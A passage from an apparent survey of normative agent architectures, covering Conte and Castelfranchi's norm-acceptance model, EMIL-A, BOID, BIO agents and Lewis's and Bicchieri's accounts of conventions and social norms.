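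In *The Mental Path of Norms*, Conte and Castelfranchi (2006) describe norms as "two-fold objects", with a mental and a social side. In their view, a norm exists outside any particular agent but affects an agent's actions only when that agent represents it mentally. They had formalised the mental side with the computer scientist Frank Dignum in *Autonomous Norm Acceptance* (1998), as a series of steps from noticing a norm to acting on it. On this account, which is a version of the causal claim, an agent who recognises a norm without forming a goal still has the obligation.

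### Why a norm is neither a built-in limit nor a regularity

In *Cognitivizing "Norms". Norm Internalization and Processing*, Castelfranchi (2013) agrees with Boella and colleagues that agents must be able to violate norms. He adds that building norms in as limits captures only half of what they do. Norms rule out some actions and discourage others, but they also give people goals they would never have had otherwise, such as filing a tax return. An agent whose intentions must all come from its own desires cannot adopt a goal from outside, so Castelfranchi concludes that the ordinary BDI design is not enough.

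Game theorists, following the philosopher David Lewis, tend to treat social norms as conventions, regular patterns of behaviour that emerge because they suit the people involved. Andrighetto, Conte and Turrini, in *Emergence In the Loop*, accept that this helps explain why egoists might come to deal fairly with one another. But it does not explain whether each egoist discovered the advantages of fairness separately or gave in to pressure from the rest. They also doubt that it can explain how norms change, except by something like mutation, whereas people often introduce new norms on purpose. Adding sanctions to the convention doesn't solve the problem, because a mugger inflicts harm too, and an agent needs a way to tell a sanction from coercion.

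The account is meant to cover both laws and unwritten social norms. Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte (2013), in *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better*, note that an institution issues laws deliberately, in writing and with defined sanctions. Social norms arise spontaneously, spread by word or example, and rely on disapproval, which is less predictable. But an agent has to recognise and reason about both in the same way. Conte's group calls the process by which a norm enters people's minds "immergence", as a counterpart to the emergence of norms from people's interactions.

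### From a candidate norm to a normative belief

The process begins with a candidate norm, which may be something another agent says or does. Suppose a delivery robot new to the city receives the message "robots must wait at red lights". In the 1998 model, the robot checks whether the message follows from a norm it already recognises. If it knows that pedestrians must wait and that lightweight robots count as pedestrians, it needs no further evidence.

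Otherwise the robot checks whether the sender is entitled to issue norms on this subject, in this context and to agents of this kind. The city's traffic department is entitled to, but a rival delivery company and the parks department are not. The robot also considers the sender's motives. If it believes that an official issued the order only to clear the pavement for his brother's delivery firm, it does not treat the order as a norm. It does not need to know the rule's purpose, as long as it has no reason to think that the rule serves only the person who issued it.

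A candidate that passes becomes a normative belief. Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010), in *Norm internalization in artificial societies*, distinguish three beliefs that the robot may now have:

- the main normative belief, that there is a norm requiring robots to wait at red lights;
- the belief of pertinence, that the norm applies to this robot;
- the enforcement belief, that the city penalises violations.

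Compliance requires both the main belief and the belief of pertinence. A cyclist may know that delivery robots have to wait without believing that the rule applies to her. The enforcement belief is optional, since a norm can exist without a sanction.

### The goal-generation rule

Burglars usually have accurate beliefs about the law on burglary, so a normative belief is clearly not enough to make an agent comply. To get from beliefs to goals, the 1998 model uses a general rule from Dignum and Conte (1998), in *Intentional agents and goal formation*. In simplified notation, it is:

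GOAL_x(q) ∧ BEL_x(INSTR(p, q)) → C-GOAL_x(p)

If agent x has the goal q and believes that p is instrumental to q, then x gains p as a candidate goal. "Instrumental" means that achieving p brings q about or brings it closer. The new goal is only a candidate because x may have better ways to reach q, or other goals that conflict with p.

The new goal also depends on the goal and belief that produced it. Andrighetto and colleagues give the example of somebody who wants to go to the beach tomorrow because she expects sunshine. As soon as she stops expecting sunshine, she no longer wants to go. They call such a goal "relativized" to the belief.

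The rule makes agents autonomous in the sense that others can influence x's goals only by changing x's beliefs, including its beliefs about what serves the goals it already has. Threats and good advice, for example, both influence x's goals by changing its beliefs.

Imitation is one application of the rule. If x wants to be like the other robots and believes that waiting at red lights is a way to be like them, waiting becomes a candidate goal for x. x does not need to believe that there is a norm or that the other robots care what it does.

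Another is goal adoption, which Castelfranchi first defines as x having a goal p just because x believes that another agent, y, has it. He points out that this definition would also cover imitation. If Anna wants the last slice of cake and Ben comes to want it because she does, Ben is copying her. He adopts her goal only if he wants *her* to get the slice. In Castelfranchi's improved definition, x's goal is therefore that y obtain p, which requires that p come true and that y know it. Under the goal-generation rule, Ben forms this goal if he believes that Anna getting the slice will serve one of his own goals, such as keeping her in a good mood.

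In norm acceptance, x believes that there is a norm requiring members of some group to do a, that it belongs to the group, and that complying would help it achieve one of its goals. It then gains a candidate goal of complying, which Conte and Castelfranchi call a normative goal. Castelfranchi adds that accepting a norm, like granting any request, involves a double adoption. The authority wants robots to wait and also wants them to adopt that goal because it asked them to. A robot that obeys adopts both goals.

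### Four robots at one red light

The rule lets us compare agents that behave the same way for different reasons. Suppose four newly delivered robots stop at the same red light. All except one, which is imitating others, believe that the city has a waiting rule and that it applies to them.

| Robot | Goal it already has | Belief that makes waiting instrumental | What would end its goal of waiting |
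|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | behave like other robots | other robots wait | other robots start crossing |
| Fine-avoider | avoid fines | the city fines robots that cross | it expects no fine |
| Safety-minded robot | avoid accidents | drivers rely on robots to obey the rule | no driver is relying on it |
| Norm-respecter | respect norms | the rule is in force | the city repeals the rule |

The imitator has not accepted a norm, because it has no normative belief. The other three have, but their normative goals depend on different things. If the city keeps the rule but stops issuing fines, only the fine-avoider loses its reason to wait. On an empty road at night, the safety-minded robot loses its reason too, while the norm-respecter still wants to wait. If the city repeals the rule, the norm-respecter loses its reason to wait, but the safety-minded robot keeps its goal as long as drivers,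 out of habit, expect robots to stand still.

The goal-generation rule fits the norm-respecter less well than the others. Waiting at the light causes the fine-avoider to escape a fine, but for the norm-respecter, waiting is itself respecting the norm. The rule covers this case only if "instrumental" includes ways of fulfilling a goal as well as means to it.

The rule also requires every accepted norm to serve a goal that the agent already has. Cecconi and colleagues say explicitly that an agent adopts another's goal if it believes that doing so will improve its chances of achieving one of its own previous goals. Castelfranchi, however, allows for terminal adoption, which serves no further purpose, and thinks that norms ideally call for it. The 1998 rule can represent terminal acceptance only by giving the agent a standing goal of respecting norms, and it doesn't explain how the agent acquires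 that goal.

### Why accepting a norm is not yet complying with it

An agent weighs a normative goal against its other goals and forms an intention to comply only if the normative goal is chosen. Castelfranchi therefore separates accepting a norm, which is forming the goal, from complying with it, which requires a further decision. In his account, an agent may drop a normative goal because it has a more important goal, has accepted a conflicting norm, is unable to comply, or realises that the norm does not apply to it. An agent that intends to comply can still violate a norm by accident, as when a robot's brakes fail on a wet kerb.

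The separation makes it possible to represent an agent that accepts a norm but breaks it. A norm-respecter that crosses on red to make way for an ambulance has not rejected the waiting rule. In Cecconi and colleagues' version of the model, the agent suspends a normative goal that is incompatible with a more important one, and resumes it when circumstances allow. The robot therefore waits at the next light without having to be persuaded again. A robot that had never accepted the rule might also cross for the ambulance, but it would have no goal of waiting to resume.

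Accepting a norm also affects how an agent regards other agents. Castelfranchi argues that because the norm applies to everyone in a group, someone who adopts it wants the other members to comply too. If they don't, she is disappointed as well as surprised, and she may reproach them. A driver who accepts the speed limit but is speeding to hospital can consistently object to other people's speeding. She may also reproach herself afterwards, which Castelfranchi attributes to the same goal, since it covers her own behaviour too.

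The separation makes less difference for some agents. Castelfranchi includes the probability and severity of punishment among the things an agent weighs when deciding whether to comply. The fine-avoider has already considered the fine in accepting the norm, so it weighs the fine twice. An agent that accepts a norm only because of the sanction behaves much like Boella and van der Torre's selfish walker, who makes only one decision.

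Neither decision creates the obligation. On Castelfranchi's account, people can refuse to follow a norm but "cannot cancel the duty". The waiting rule therefore applies even to the robot that never accepts it, so the model can describe that robot as a violator when it crosses.

### What the normative belief is about

The model explains how a belief that there is a norm leads to a goal and then to an intention, but the belief is still about a norm, or an obligation. The account would be circular as a definition of obligation, since robots would have an obligation to wait because they believed they had one. Andrighetto and colleagues' definition of a norm has a similar problem. They define a norm as behaviour that spreads through a society to the extent that a matching prescription spreads too, producing shared normative beliefs and goals. But they define a normative belief as a belief that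 an action is obligatory, forbidden or permitted.

One way out is to restate the content of the belief as something that somebody wants. Castelfranchi gives a formula of this kind for goals that concern a whole group. With minor changes of notation, it is:

BEL_x(GOAL_y(∀z ∈ C: DOES(z, a)))

This means x believes y has the goal that every member z of the group C does a. It contains no deontic word. If y is the city, the belief is close to Boella and van der Torre's first condition for an obligation.

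However, a gang leader may want every shopkeeper in the street to pay protection money, and the shopkeepers may well believe this without believing that there is a norm. Andrighetto, Conte and Turrini make the general point that a norm is more than the will of a private agent, even one whose commands have force. The belief must therefore be that "there is a norm prohibiting" the action, and whether that belief is correct depends on the source of the command. They leave the question of what makes a source normative for later work. They also describe a norm intuitively as "a legitimate prescription", but "legitimate" needs explaining as much as "obligatory" does.

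Conte and Castelfranchi later answer that norms, like conventions, are impersonal commands (2006). Castelfranchi (2013) explains that someone who issues a norm does not speak in his own name, and addresses people as members of a group rather than as individuals. Uniforms, official documents and the symbols of an office signal this impersonality. He considers the change from the prince's thugs to policemen a fundamental step in history, though he also finds something sham and hypocritical in it.

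They also deny that an authority must exist before a norm can. A regularity can become a norm once people believe that their community prescribes it, so a norm can depend on what its addressees believe others generally require of them. This explains how the farmers could have a norm without a legislator. But the account is still circular, with an added step, because "prescribes" must mean more than "wants". Otherwise, a street full of gang members who want shopkeepers to pay up would have a norm that shopkeepers pay up.

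The circularity is less of a problem for the causal claim. A robot that wrongly believes a city has a waiting rule goes through the same steps as one that believes it correctly, and the model explains both equally well. But it doesn't explain what would make the belief true. Castelfranchi (2015), in *A Cognitive Framing for Norm Change*, holds that norms are both "within minds and out of minds". Philosophers of law still debate what norms are, and Di Lucia and Passerini Glazel (2026), in *The dialectic of real and ideal in the phenomenology of the normative*, discuss whether they are "mere mental objects".

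### EMIL-A, an agent that has to discover its norms

The EMIL project turned the account into an agent design called EMIL-A. It includes a mechanism for finding out what the norms are, which Broersen and colleagues' design with separate obligations lacks. Cecconi and colleagues describe three modules that work in series, and the process can stop at any of them. The recognition module takes in a message or an observed action and may produce a normative belief. The adoption module may turn that belief into a normative goal, and the compliance module may turn the goal into an action.

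Each input to the recognition module has four parts: the agent that it comes from, the action in question, the type of input and the agent that receives it. The type matters most. Cecconi and colleagues illustrate the types with a norm of answering when asked:

| Type of input | Example |
|---|---|
| Deontic | "You must answer when asked." |
| Normative valuation | "It is impolite not to answer when asked." |
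| Assertion | "When asked, Paul answers." |
| Request | "Could you answer when asked?" |
| Behaviour | Somebody answers when asked. |

Only a deontic or a normative valuation creates a candidate normative belief, which goes into working memory. The agent then pays closer attention to inputs about the same action, including ordinary assertions, requests and behaviour. If no further evidence arrives within a fixed time, the agent discards the candidate. If the proportion of people it has seen complying passes a threshold, the candidate becomes a normative belief. The agent stores this belief on the "normative board", a long-term memory that ranks norms by salience, or how active and important each appears to be in the group.

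An EMIL-A agent in the third farmer's position would form a normative belief only if somebody told her that farmers must keep their sheep at home, or that it is wrong not to. Watching her neighbours do so would not be enough, and neither would being told if she saw sheep wandering everywhere. The design thus distinguishes norms from regularities in behaviour, as the theory requires.

It departs from the 1998 model in its treatment of authority. The input records who sent the message, but the procedure that Cecconi and colleagues describe checks for widespread compliance, not whether the sender had any right to issue a norm. It therefore does not separate valid laws from the gang leader's demands, as the theory was supposed to do. An agent of this kind would fail to recognise a valid law that nearly everybody ignored or that came into force this morning, and it could mistake the gang leader's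 demand for a norm if he said "must" and most shopkeepers paid.

The agents in Cecconi and colleagues' simulations also used a simplified version of EMIL-A, in which only the recognition module guided decisions. Those simulations can therefore provide little evidence about the separation between accepting a norm and complying with it.

### Internalised norms and habits

An EMIL-A agent ordinarily accepts a norm to avoid punishment, as the fine-avoider does. Andrighetto and colleagues say that an agent has internalised a norm when its normative goal depends only on the main normative belief, and no longer on an expected sanction. The fine-avoider has then become a norm-respecter, at least for this norm.

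Castelfranchi explains how people make this change through upbringing and, paradoxically, punishment. He thinks the main purpose of punishment is to teach people to obey for reasons other than avoiding it. A penalty conveys that the act was wrong, and over time people may take on the goal of obeying norms for its own sake. Parents encourage this when they move from "I don't want you to say dirty words" to "One should not say dirty words", and answer "Why?" with "Because it is so!" The child learns to treat the rule as something other than her mother's wish or a means to some benefit. This partly explains where a standing goal of respecting norms comes from, although Castelfranchi offers it as theory, not as an experimental result.

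People also comply without deliberating. A driver who sees a red light usually just brakes, and Castelfranchi describes this as a shortcut from recognising a situation to responding to it, which bypasses the normative belief and the decision. The driver can still deliberate when needed. If an ambulance comes up behind with its siren on, the driver may remember that crossing on red is illegal and decide it's better to cross anyway. For some norms, such as paying taxes, the shortcut never develops and complying continues to take conscious thought.

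Joshua Epstein, whom Andrighetto and colleagues discuss, goes further and treats internalisation as learning not to think about norms. He remarks that he got dressed one morning and "never considered being a nudist for the day". Andrighetto and colleagues object that this view doesn't distinguish between acting out of a sense of duty and acting out of habit, or explain how a driver who stops automatically at a red light can respond when a policeman waves her on. They want an agent that can go back to making a decision about something it has been doing out of habit.

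In their extended design, EMIL-I-A, an agent stops calculating the costs and benefits of complying with a norm and complies automatically once two conditions hold. The norm's salience must be above a threshold, and the agent must have done the calculation a certain number of times. In the general description of the design, those calculations must also have come out the same way each time.

Salience runs from 0 to 1 and rises or falls with what the agent does and sees. The agent's own compliance has a weight of 0.99, each neighbour it sees complying has a weight of 0.33, and each unpunished violation has a weight of −0.66. A punishment that comes with a message about the norm has a weight of 0.99, three times that of one that only imposes a cost, because the message makes it clearer that a norm is involved. The agent keeps tracking salience after it has internalised the norm, and if salience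 falls far enough, it starts calculating again whether to comply. In simulations, the more agents there were with this ability, the longer they kept cooperating after punishment ended.

These two conditions produce a habit rather than the goal of respecting a norm for its own sake. Before internalising a norm, the simulated agents violate it if they think the chance of punishment is 30 per cent or less. Suppose one of them has stopped at red lights many times, always because the risk of a fine was above 30 per cent. If the norm is salient enough, the agent internalises it and keeps stopping for a while even after the fines end. But once it has seen enough unpunished violations, it calculates the risk again. It finds that the risk is now below 30 per cent and crosses, whereas an agent that had come to respect the rule would still have a reason to wait.

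## Obligations as a separate motive alongside desires

In Conte and Castelfranchi's model, a robot adopts the goal of waiting at a red light only if it thinks that waiting will serve a goal it already has. Other researchers drop this condition. They treat obligations, like desires, as basic motives, and the two interact only when the agent decides which goals to adopt. An obligation can then give the agent a goal directly, whether or not that goal serves something the agent already wants.

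In *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg separate obligations from desires because the two have different origins. Desires arise inside an agent, whereas obligations arise from its dealings with others, such as promises, contracts and orders for goods. The agent owes an obligation to somebody in particular and usually faces a penalty for not fulfilling it. For example, an agent that orders a book becomes obliged to pay the bookseller when it places the order, whether or not it ever wants to pay. Dignum and colleagues reserve "obligation" for such commitments and use "norm" for the more stable rules of a group the agent belongs to.

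If a designer writes every obligation into the agent as a goal, any conflict between what the agent wants and what it owes must be settled beforehand, because most models require goals to be consistent. The agent then has no record of the conflict and can't reconsider it when a penalty rises or a desire fades. Merging obligations with desires avoids this problem because desires may conflict, but the agent then can't tell which side of a conflict is its own interest and which is an obligation to someone else.

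### Three sellers and one book

Dignum and colleagues describe a shopping program whose owner wants a certain book as cheaply as possible. The program finds the book at Amazon for $40, bids $35 for a copy on eBay, and asks a broker called El Cheapo to look for another, promising to buy it if it costs less than $30. The owner then says that the book must arrive by Monday, so the program orders from Amazon to be safe. Just then it wins the eBay auction, and El Cheapo reports a copy for $28.

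The program now has three obligations to pay, but its owner needs only one book and has a budget of $50. Even the two cheapest copies would cost $63 together. Cancelling the Amazon order costs $10, although Amazon may waive the fee for a regular customer. Backing out on eBay is free but damages the owner's public reputation. Backing out of the deal with El Cheapo may cause some hassle, but no other seller will hear about it.

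| Seller the program pays | Total cost with Amazon's fee | Total cost if Amazon waives the fee | Motive that ranks this option first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $40 | $40 | obligations |
| eBay | $45 | $35 | norms |
| El Cheapo | $38 | $28 | desires |

Dignum and colleagues rank the obligations by their penalties, which favours paying Amazon. The norms favour paying eBay, because they require the program to keep all its commitments if it can and otherwise to put public ones first, since losing a public reputation does the most social harm. The desire to spend as little as possible favours paying El Cheapo, even if the program has to pay Amazon's fee. A program that compared only total costs would have paid El Cheapo without representing that it was breaking a commitment.

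Obligations are less separate from desires than the argument suggests. Amazon's $10 fee counts both as the penalty attached to an obligation and as part of the cost that the program has a desire to keep low. Someone who wants to reduce obligations to desires could reply that wanting to avoid penalties is already a desire, so only the norm about public commitments adds a new kind of motive.

### From three rankings to one goal

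In the formal version, each motive has its own ranking of possible worlds. For desires, one world ranks above another if it satisfies all the same desires and at least one more. Worlds are ranked by their benefit to society for norms, and by the punishment the agent would face for obligations. An agent has an obligation to bring about p in situation q if, on the punishment ranking, q with p comes above q without p, and p holds in all the best worlds where q does. Each creditor has a separate punishment ranking, so an agent can have an obligation to Bill to do something and an obligation to Chris not to do it, which axiom D of standard deontic logic rules out. An agent still cannot have contradictory obligations to the same creditor.

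The agent needs a single ranking to choose a goal, but no way of producing one is fully satisfactory. Kenneth Arrow proved, in a theorem best known for its bearing on voting, that no general method of merging rankings meets all of a short list of plausible conditions. Doyle and Wellman showed in 1991 that the problem also arises for preferences within one agent. Designers often give up Arrow's condition that no single ranking always decides the result, and use a fixed order of priority. Dignum and colleagues call an agent dutiful if it puts obligations first, social if it puts norms first and hedonistic if it puts desires first. The dutiful agent pays Amazon, the social one eBay and the hedonistic one El Cheapo.

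Under a fixed order, a strong desire can never outweigh a trivial obligation. A common scale, such as money or utility, would allow this, but Dignum and colleagues object that it gives each motive the same weight in every situation. An extra $10 matters less to someone with a high income, and an obligation to a person matters more the better one knows and trusts them. This objection applies to fixed weights rather than to a common scale, because a utility function can value the same $10 differently in different circumstances.

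They suggest a simple majority rule instead: choose the option that at least two of the three motives prefer. They also defend the rule for each possible pair:

- If desires and obligations agree against the norms, the agent took on those obligations by choice, so it apparently considers them more important than the norms.
- If desires and norms agree against the obligations, the agent's interests match society's, and the main loser is the one party to whom it owes the obligation.
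- If obligations and norms agree against the desires, the agent should comply, because it will need the cooperation of others later and they may punish it.

The rule cannot settle the case of the book, where each motive would lead the program to a different seller. The program could fall back on a fixed order or compare the consequences of each choice. In the paper, it investigates further and removes the conflict. It persuades Amazon to waive the fee and offers to pay eBay, then finds that the seller there had misdescribed the book, which lets it cancel the bid. It buys from El Cheapo for $28 without letting anyone down. This is a sensible way to handle a conflict of obligations, but it leaves open what the program should have done if the eBay description had been accurate.

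### The BOID architecture

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) turned the fixed order of priority into a working design for an agent with four components: beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Leendert van der Torre, one of the designers, soon afterwards helped develop the theory that reduces obligations to the goals of a normative agent. The two projects are compatible, because an obligation can be one of the city's goals without being one of the robot's own desires.

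Broersen and colleagues give two main reasons for a separate obligations component. It lets an agent take account of social commitments, and it allows for violations, since an agent must be able to set an obligation aside when a desire is stronger or when it cannot fulfil two obligations at once.

Each component consists of conditional rules, such as "if I go to the conference, I must stay within budget". The agent uses them to build up a set of statements, which ends up containing its goals:

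1. It starts with its observations, which no rule can override.
2. It applies belief rules until no more of them apply.
3. It moves to the next component in its order of priority and applies one rule from there.
4. It returns to its beliefs to work out what follows, and then repeats the previous step, moving on to a later component only when the earlier ones have nothing to add.
5. It stops when no rule in any component adds anything, and passes the set to a planner, which chooses actions.

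A rule applies only if its condition is already in the set and its conclusion does not contradict anything there. Rules applied earlier can therefore block later ones, so the order of priority resolves conflicts. Broersen and colleagues list fifteen types of conflict, one for every combination of the four components, from a clash between two desires (to smoke and to be healthy) to a clash among all four.

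The four components can be ordered in 24 ways, but Broersen and colleagues consider only the six orders that start with beliefs, which they call realistic. An agent that put its desires first might plan a long holiday while believing that it can't get time off work. The order of the other three components (obligations, intentions and desires) determines the type of agent. Agents are social if they put obligations before desires and selfish if they do the reverse. Agents that put intentions before both are stable, or "simple-minded", because they keep to earlier decisions.

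These types allow more kinds of violation than the contrast between selfish and respectful agents in a violation game. Suppose an agent already intends to go to the cinema when it acquires an obligation to visit its mother. If its order is beliefs, intentions, obligations, desires (BIOD), it is a social agent, but it still goes to the cinema unless something makes it reconsider.

### A hotel bill under two orders of priority

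One of the paper's examples involves all four components. An agent intends to go to a conference and has an obligation not to spend too much on the trip. It can afford a cheap flight and a good hotel, or an expensive flight and a cheap hotel. It would like the good hotel, but knows that the secretary has already booked an expensive flight.

The rules printed in the paper do not quite produce its results, because they pair the expensive flight with the good hotel and omit the belief that the two together cost too much. With these mistakes corrected, the agent has six rules:

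| Component | Condition | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | none | expensive flight |
| Belief | expensive flight, within budget | cheap hotel |
| Belief | expensive flight, good hotel | over budget |
| Intention | none | conference |
| Obligation | conference | within budget |
| Desire | none | good hotel |

A social agent of type BIOD first derives the expensive flight from its beliefs, then the conference from its intentions, and then "within budget" from its obligations. It applies its beliefs again and concludes that it must take a cheap hotel. It considers its desires last, and the rule about the good hotel does not apply because it contradicts what the agent has already derived.

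A selfish agent of type BIDO also begins with the flight and the conference, but then considers its desires and adds the good hotel. It now believes that it will go over budget, which blocks the obligation. Without the third belief, nothing would have blocked the obligation rule, and the agent would have booked the expensive flight and the good hotel with "within budget" still among its goals, without noticing the conflict.

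In both runs, the agent deals with one consequence at a time and never returns to earlier ones. Broersen and colleagues use an example from earlier work by Dignum and others to explain why this is sometimes inadequate. Al is obliged to do one task for Bob and another for Chris, but he cannot do both. If he decides not to help Bob, he must tell him. Bob's task may be trivial, but if Al lets him down without telling him, Bob will think Al is unreliable. Al should consider this before he chooses, but his duty to tell Bob arises only after he has decided not to help him.

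Broersen and colleagues describe a fuller version of BOID in which several rules may have equal priority. The agent works out a complete set of statements for each way of resolving the tie before selecting one. If the planner finds no feasible plan for that set, the agent tries the next best. Broersen and colleagues list several selection methods, including choosing at random, but admit that all have drawbacks.

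### BIO agents and the cost of compliance

Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo (2008) rebuilt this kind of agent in defeasible logic, a logic for rules that hold unless there is evidence to the contrary. They called these agents BIO agents, for belief, intention and obligation. An agent can establish a conclusion only if an applicable rule supports it and a stronger rule defeats each applicable rule against it. The designer can state which of two particular rules is stronger, or that rules of one kind always defeat rules of another. An agent is realistic if its beliefs defeat its intentions, and social if its obligations defeat its intentions.

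BIO agents can also convert one kind of rule into another. An agent that believes Madrid is in Spain and intends to go to Madrid can use the belief to form an intention to go to Spain. Unrestricted conversion would be a mistake, because a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and expects it to hurt would then intend the pain. A stronger rule against pain can block that conversion.

Conversion makes compliance harder to define. Suppose a delivery robot intends to carry a full load and to take a certain bridge, and believes that doing both will put it over the bridge's legal weight limit. Conversion then gives it an intention to exceed the limit. If obligations only defeat conflicting intentions, the robot loses that intention but keeps the two that will cause it to exceed the limit. To comply, it has to give up one of them. With many intentions and laws, there are many combinations to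 consider. Governatori and Rotolo proved that deciding whether an agent can restore compliance by dropping some of its intentions is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. A designer has to choose between a quick check that misses violations like the robot's and a thorough one that may take too long.

### Ranked outcomes filtered by norms

BOID and BIO agents have separate rules for each attitude. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2016), in *The rationale behind the concept of goal*, argue that desires, goals and intentions do not need separate rules, because all three can come from one list of outcomes that the agent finds acceptable, ranked from best to worst. In their example, Alice is deciding what to do on Saturday afternoon. Her first choice is to visit John, her second is to visit her parents, and her third is to watch a film at home.

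Every item on the agent's list is a desire. Her goal is the best item, unless a stronger preference rules it out. Her intention is the best item that does not conflict with her beliefs, and her social intention is the best item that conflicts with neither her beliefs nor the norms. In one version of the story, John has been sentenced to home confinement, and the law bans visitors for the first two months.

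| John's situation | Alice's goal | Alice's intention | Alice's social intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home and free | visit John | visit John | visit John |
| Away for the weekend | visit John | visit her parents | visit her parents |
| Confined at home, no visitors allowed | visit John | visit John | visit her parents |

In the last case, Alice's intention differs from her social intention, and the logic does not determine which she acts on, so she or her designer must decide.

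This account reduces three attitudes to one, contrary to Bratman's view that intentions cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires, but it keeps obligations separate, with their own rules and ranked lists. In one such list, a driver must not cause damage, must pay compensation if she does, and faces foreclosure if she doesn't pay. *Sequence Semantics for Normative Agents* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2016) uses different symbols for obligation lists and the agent's own lists because they express different parties' preferences. For example, the law ranks compliance above a fine, while a company may prefer to pay the fine. With only one list, a designer would have to leave out either the law's ranking or the company's.

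The account is also efficient. Governatori and colleagues prove that the time needed to compute all of an agent's attitudes grows only in proportion to the size of its rulebook, measured by the number of rules and of the statements in them. The account achieves this by using the quick kind of check. With that check, the robot at the bridge would still have social intentions to carry a full load and to cross, and would lack only the one to exceed the weight limit.

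Norms also have a smaller role in this account than in BOID, where an obligation rule can add a new goal. For Alice, a norm only removes items from a list she already has. If none of her lists includes filing a tax return, an obligation to file one stops her from forming a social intention not to file, but does not give her an intention to file. The designer has to add filing to one of the lists, perhaps with a rule that makes it acceptable whenever it is obligatory. Castelfranchi's complaint that built-in limits capture only half of what norms do also applies to this filter.

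### Relabelling obligations as desires

A reductionist can object that a fixed order of priority determines which motive prevails but does not explain why obligations motivate an agent at all. BOID's formal definition strengthens this objection, because the calculation depends only on the order in which rules apply. If a designer moves the conference traveller's obligation to stay within budget into the desires component but keeps its place in the order, just ahead of the desire for a good hotel, the agent reaches the same conclusions. A social agent therefore makes the same choices as one with a strong desire to do whatever its obligations require.

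Jan Broersen later accepted part of this criticism. In *BOID\**, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) say that the original BOID, like most systems for reasoning about obligations, leaves the reasoning behind its priorities implicit. In their example, an agent that has promised to meet a friend for lunch passes a drowning child on the way. The agent does the right thing because BOID's designer has given the rule about helping a higher priority than the rule about keeping the appointment. But neither the promise nor the sight of the child explains why one rule should outrank the other.

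Their revised design adds rules that work backwards from a purpose to an action, such as "to save a life, help the child" and "to avoid breaking a promise, go to lunch." The agent starts with the purposes it accepts without further justification and traces each one back to an action and the circumstances that call for it. When it compares these purposes, it ranks saving a life above keeping a promise, so it forms a new intention to help the child and lowers the priority of its earlier intention to go to lunch.

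This explains the choice better, since the agent can now cite a reason for helping the child. But the designer still has to rank the two purposes, so the reductionist can ask why saving a life motivates the agent and why it ranks above keeping a promise. The reductionist faces a similar question, however, about the norm-respecter's standing goal of respecting norms. Both sides leave some motives unexplained, though the reductionist's theory has fewer kinds of them.

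The better argument for keeping obligations separate is that obligations and desires should change for different reasons. If the traveller's employer raises the travel budget, the agent should revise its obligation but not its taste in hotels, and it should keep the obligation if the traveller stops caring about hotels. Once the designer has relabelled the obligation as a desire, nothing in the two rules shows which one depends on the employer. The reductionist can fix this by linking the relabelled desire to a belief about the employer's policy, as Conte's group links a normative goal to a normative belief. The agent would then revise the rule at the right time, but its designer would again be distinguishing obligations from other desires, this time by the beliefs they depend on.

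## Norms built from what members of a group expect, prefer and accept

The traveller's spending limit depends on an employer's decision, and the robot's duty to wait depends on what a city wants. But nobody decided that mourners should wear black, and nobody has the authority to repeal the rule. If such a norm consists of attitudes at all, they must be the attitudes of the people who live by it. Some theorists build the norm from what those people prefer and expect of one another, and others from what they accept. Both groups make the definitional claim without needing a normative agent.

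### Conventions without duties

Expectation theories derive from David Lewis's 1969 analysis of convention. Lewis studied coordination problems, in which people want their actions to fit together and can do this in more than one way. Drivers, for instance, all want to be on the same side of the road but hardly care which. Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, give the example of friends who meet for lunch at the same inn every Friday at noon. Another inn or half past twelve would have done just as well.

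For Lewis, a regularity R in how a population behaves in some recurring situation is a convention if, nearly every time the situation arises:

1. nearly everyone conforms to R;
2. nearly everyone expects nearly everyone else to conform;
3. people have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. nearly everyone wants any further person, themselves included, to conform if nearly all the others do;
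5. people would feel the same way about some rival regularity, incompatible with R, if nearly everyone followed that instead.

These facts must also be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. The friends satisfy the definition without having promised anything. Each goes to the inn because he or she wants company and expects to find the others there.

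Lewis thought that every convention was also a norm, because people who fail to conform disappoint others' reasonable expectations and are thought badly of for it. Southwood and Eriksson disagree. They imagine that the friends had moralistic parents and now loathe social obligations, so they enjoy the lunches only on the clear understanding that nobody has to come. All of Lewis's conditions for a convention hold, yet nobody thinks a friend who stays away has done anything wrong.

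Andrighetto, Tummolini and colleagues, in *A convention or (tacit) agreement betwixt us*, doubt that a reasonable expectation is enough to create a duty. Suppose Alice expects Bob to do something because John, whom she trusts, told her that Bob would. If Bob did nothing to encourage her, it is hard to see why he has to do it. They think a tacit agreement is also needed. When people know what others expect of them and say nothing, their silence confirms the expectation, and among people who value not being hostile to one another this creates a commitment. The lunching friends have said explicitly that nobody has to come, so on this view, too, they owe one another nothing.

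### Bicchieri's conditions for a social norm

The two farmers who could graze their sheep on each other's fields do not have a coordination problem. Lewis's fourth condition fails for them, because a farmer whose neighbour stays at home would rather trespass. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave an account of norms for situations like this one, where people's interests partly conflict, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). On this account, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough of its members meet two conditions:

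- they know that the rule exists and applies to situations of this kind;
- they prefer to conform to it, provided they believe that enough other people conform and that enough other people expect them to conform.

In a variant of the second condition, they also believe that the others want them to conform and may punish them if they don't.

"Expect" has two meanings here. A farmer who expects her neighbour to stay at home may just be predicting what he will do, which Bicchieri calls an empirical expectation. She may also think he ought to stay at home, and his belief that she thinks so is a normative expectation. The lunching friends have only the empirical kind. Because people can have one kind without the other, experimenters can vary them separately and see which one people respond to.

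On this account, a norm can exist even if nobody follows it. Suppose both farmers would keep their sheep at home if they trusted each other to do the same, but a run of bad years has destroyed their trust. They still know the rule and still have the conditional preference, so the norm exists even though neither keeps their sheep at home.

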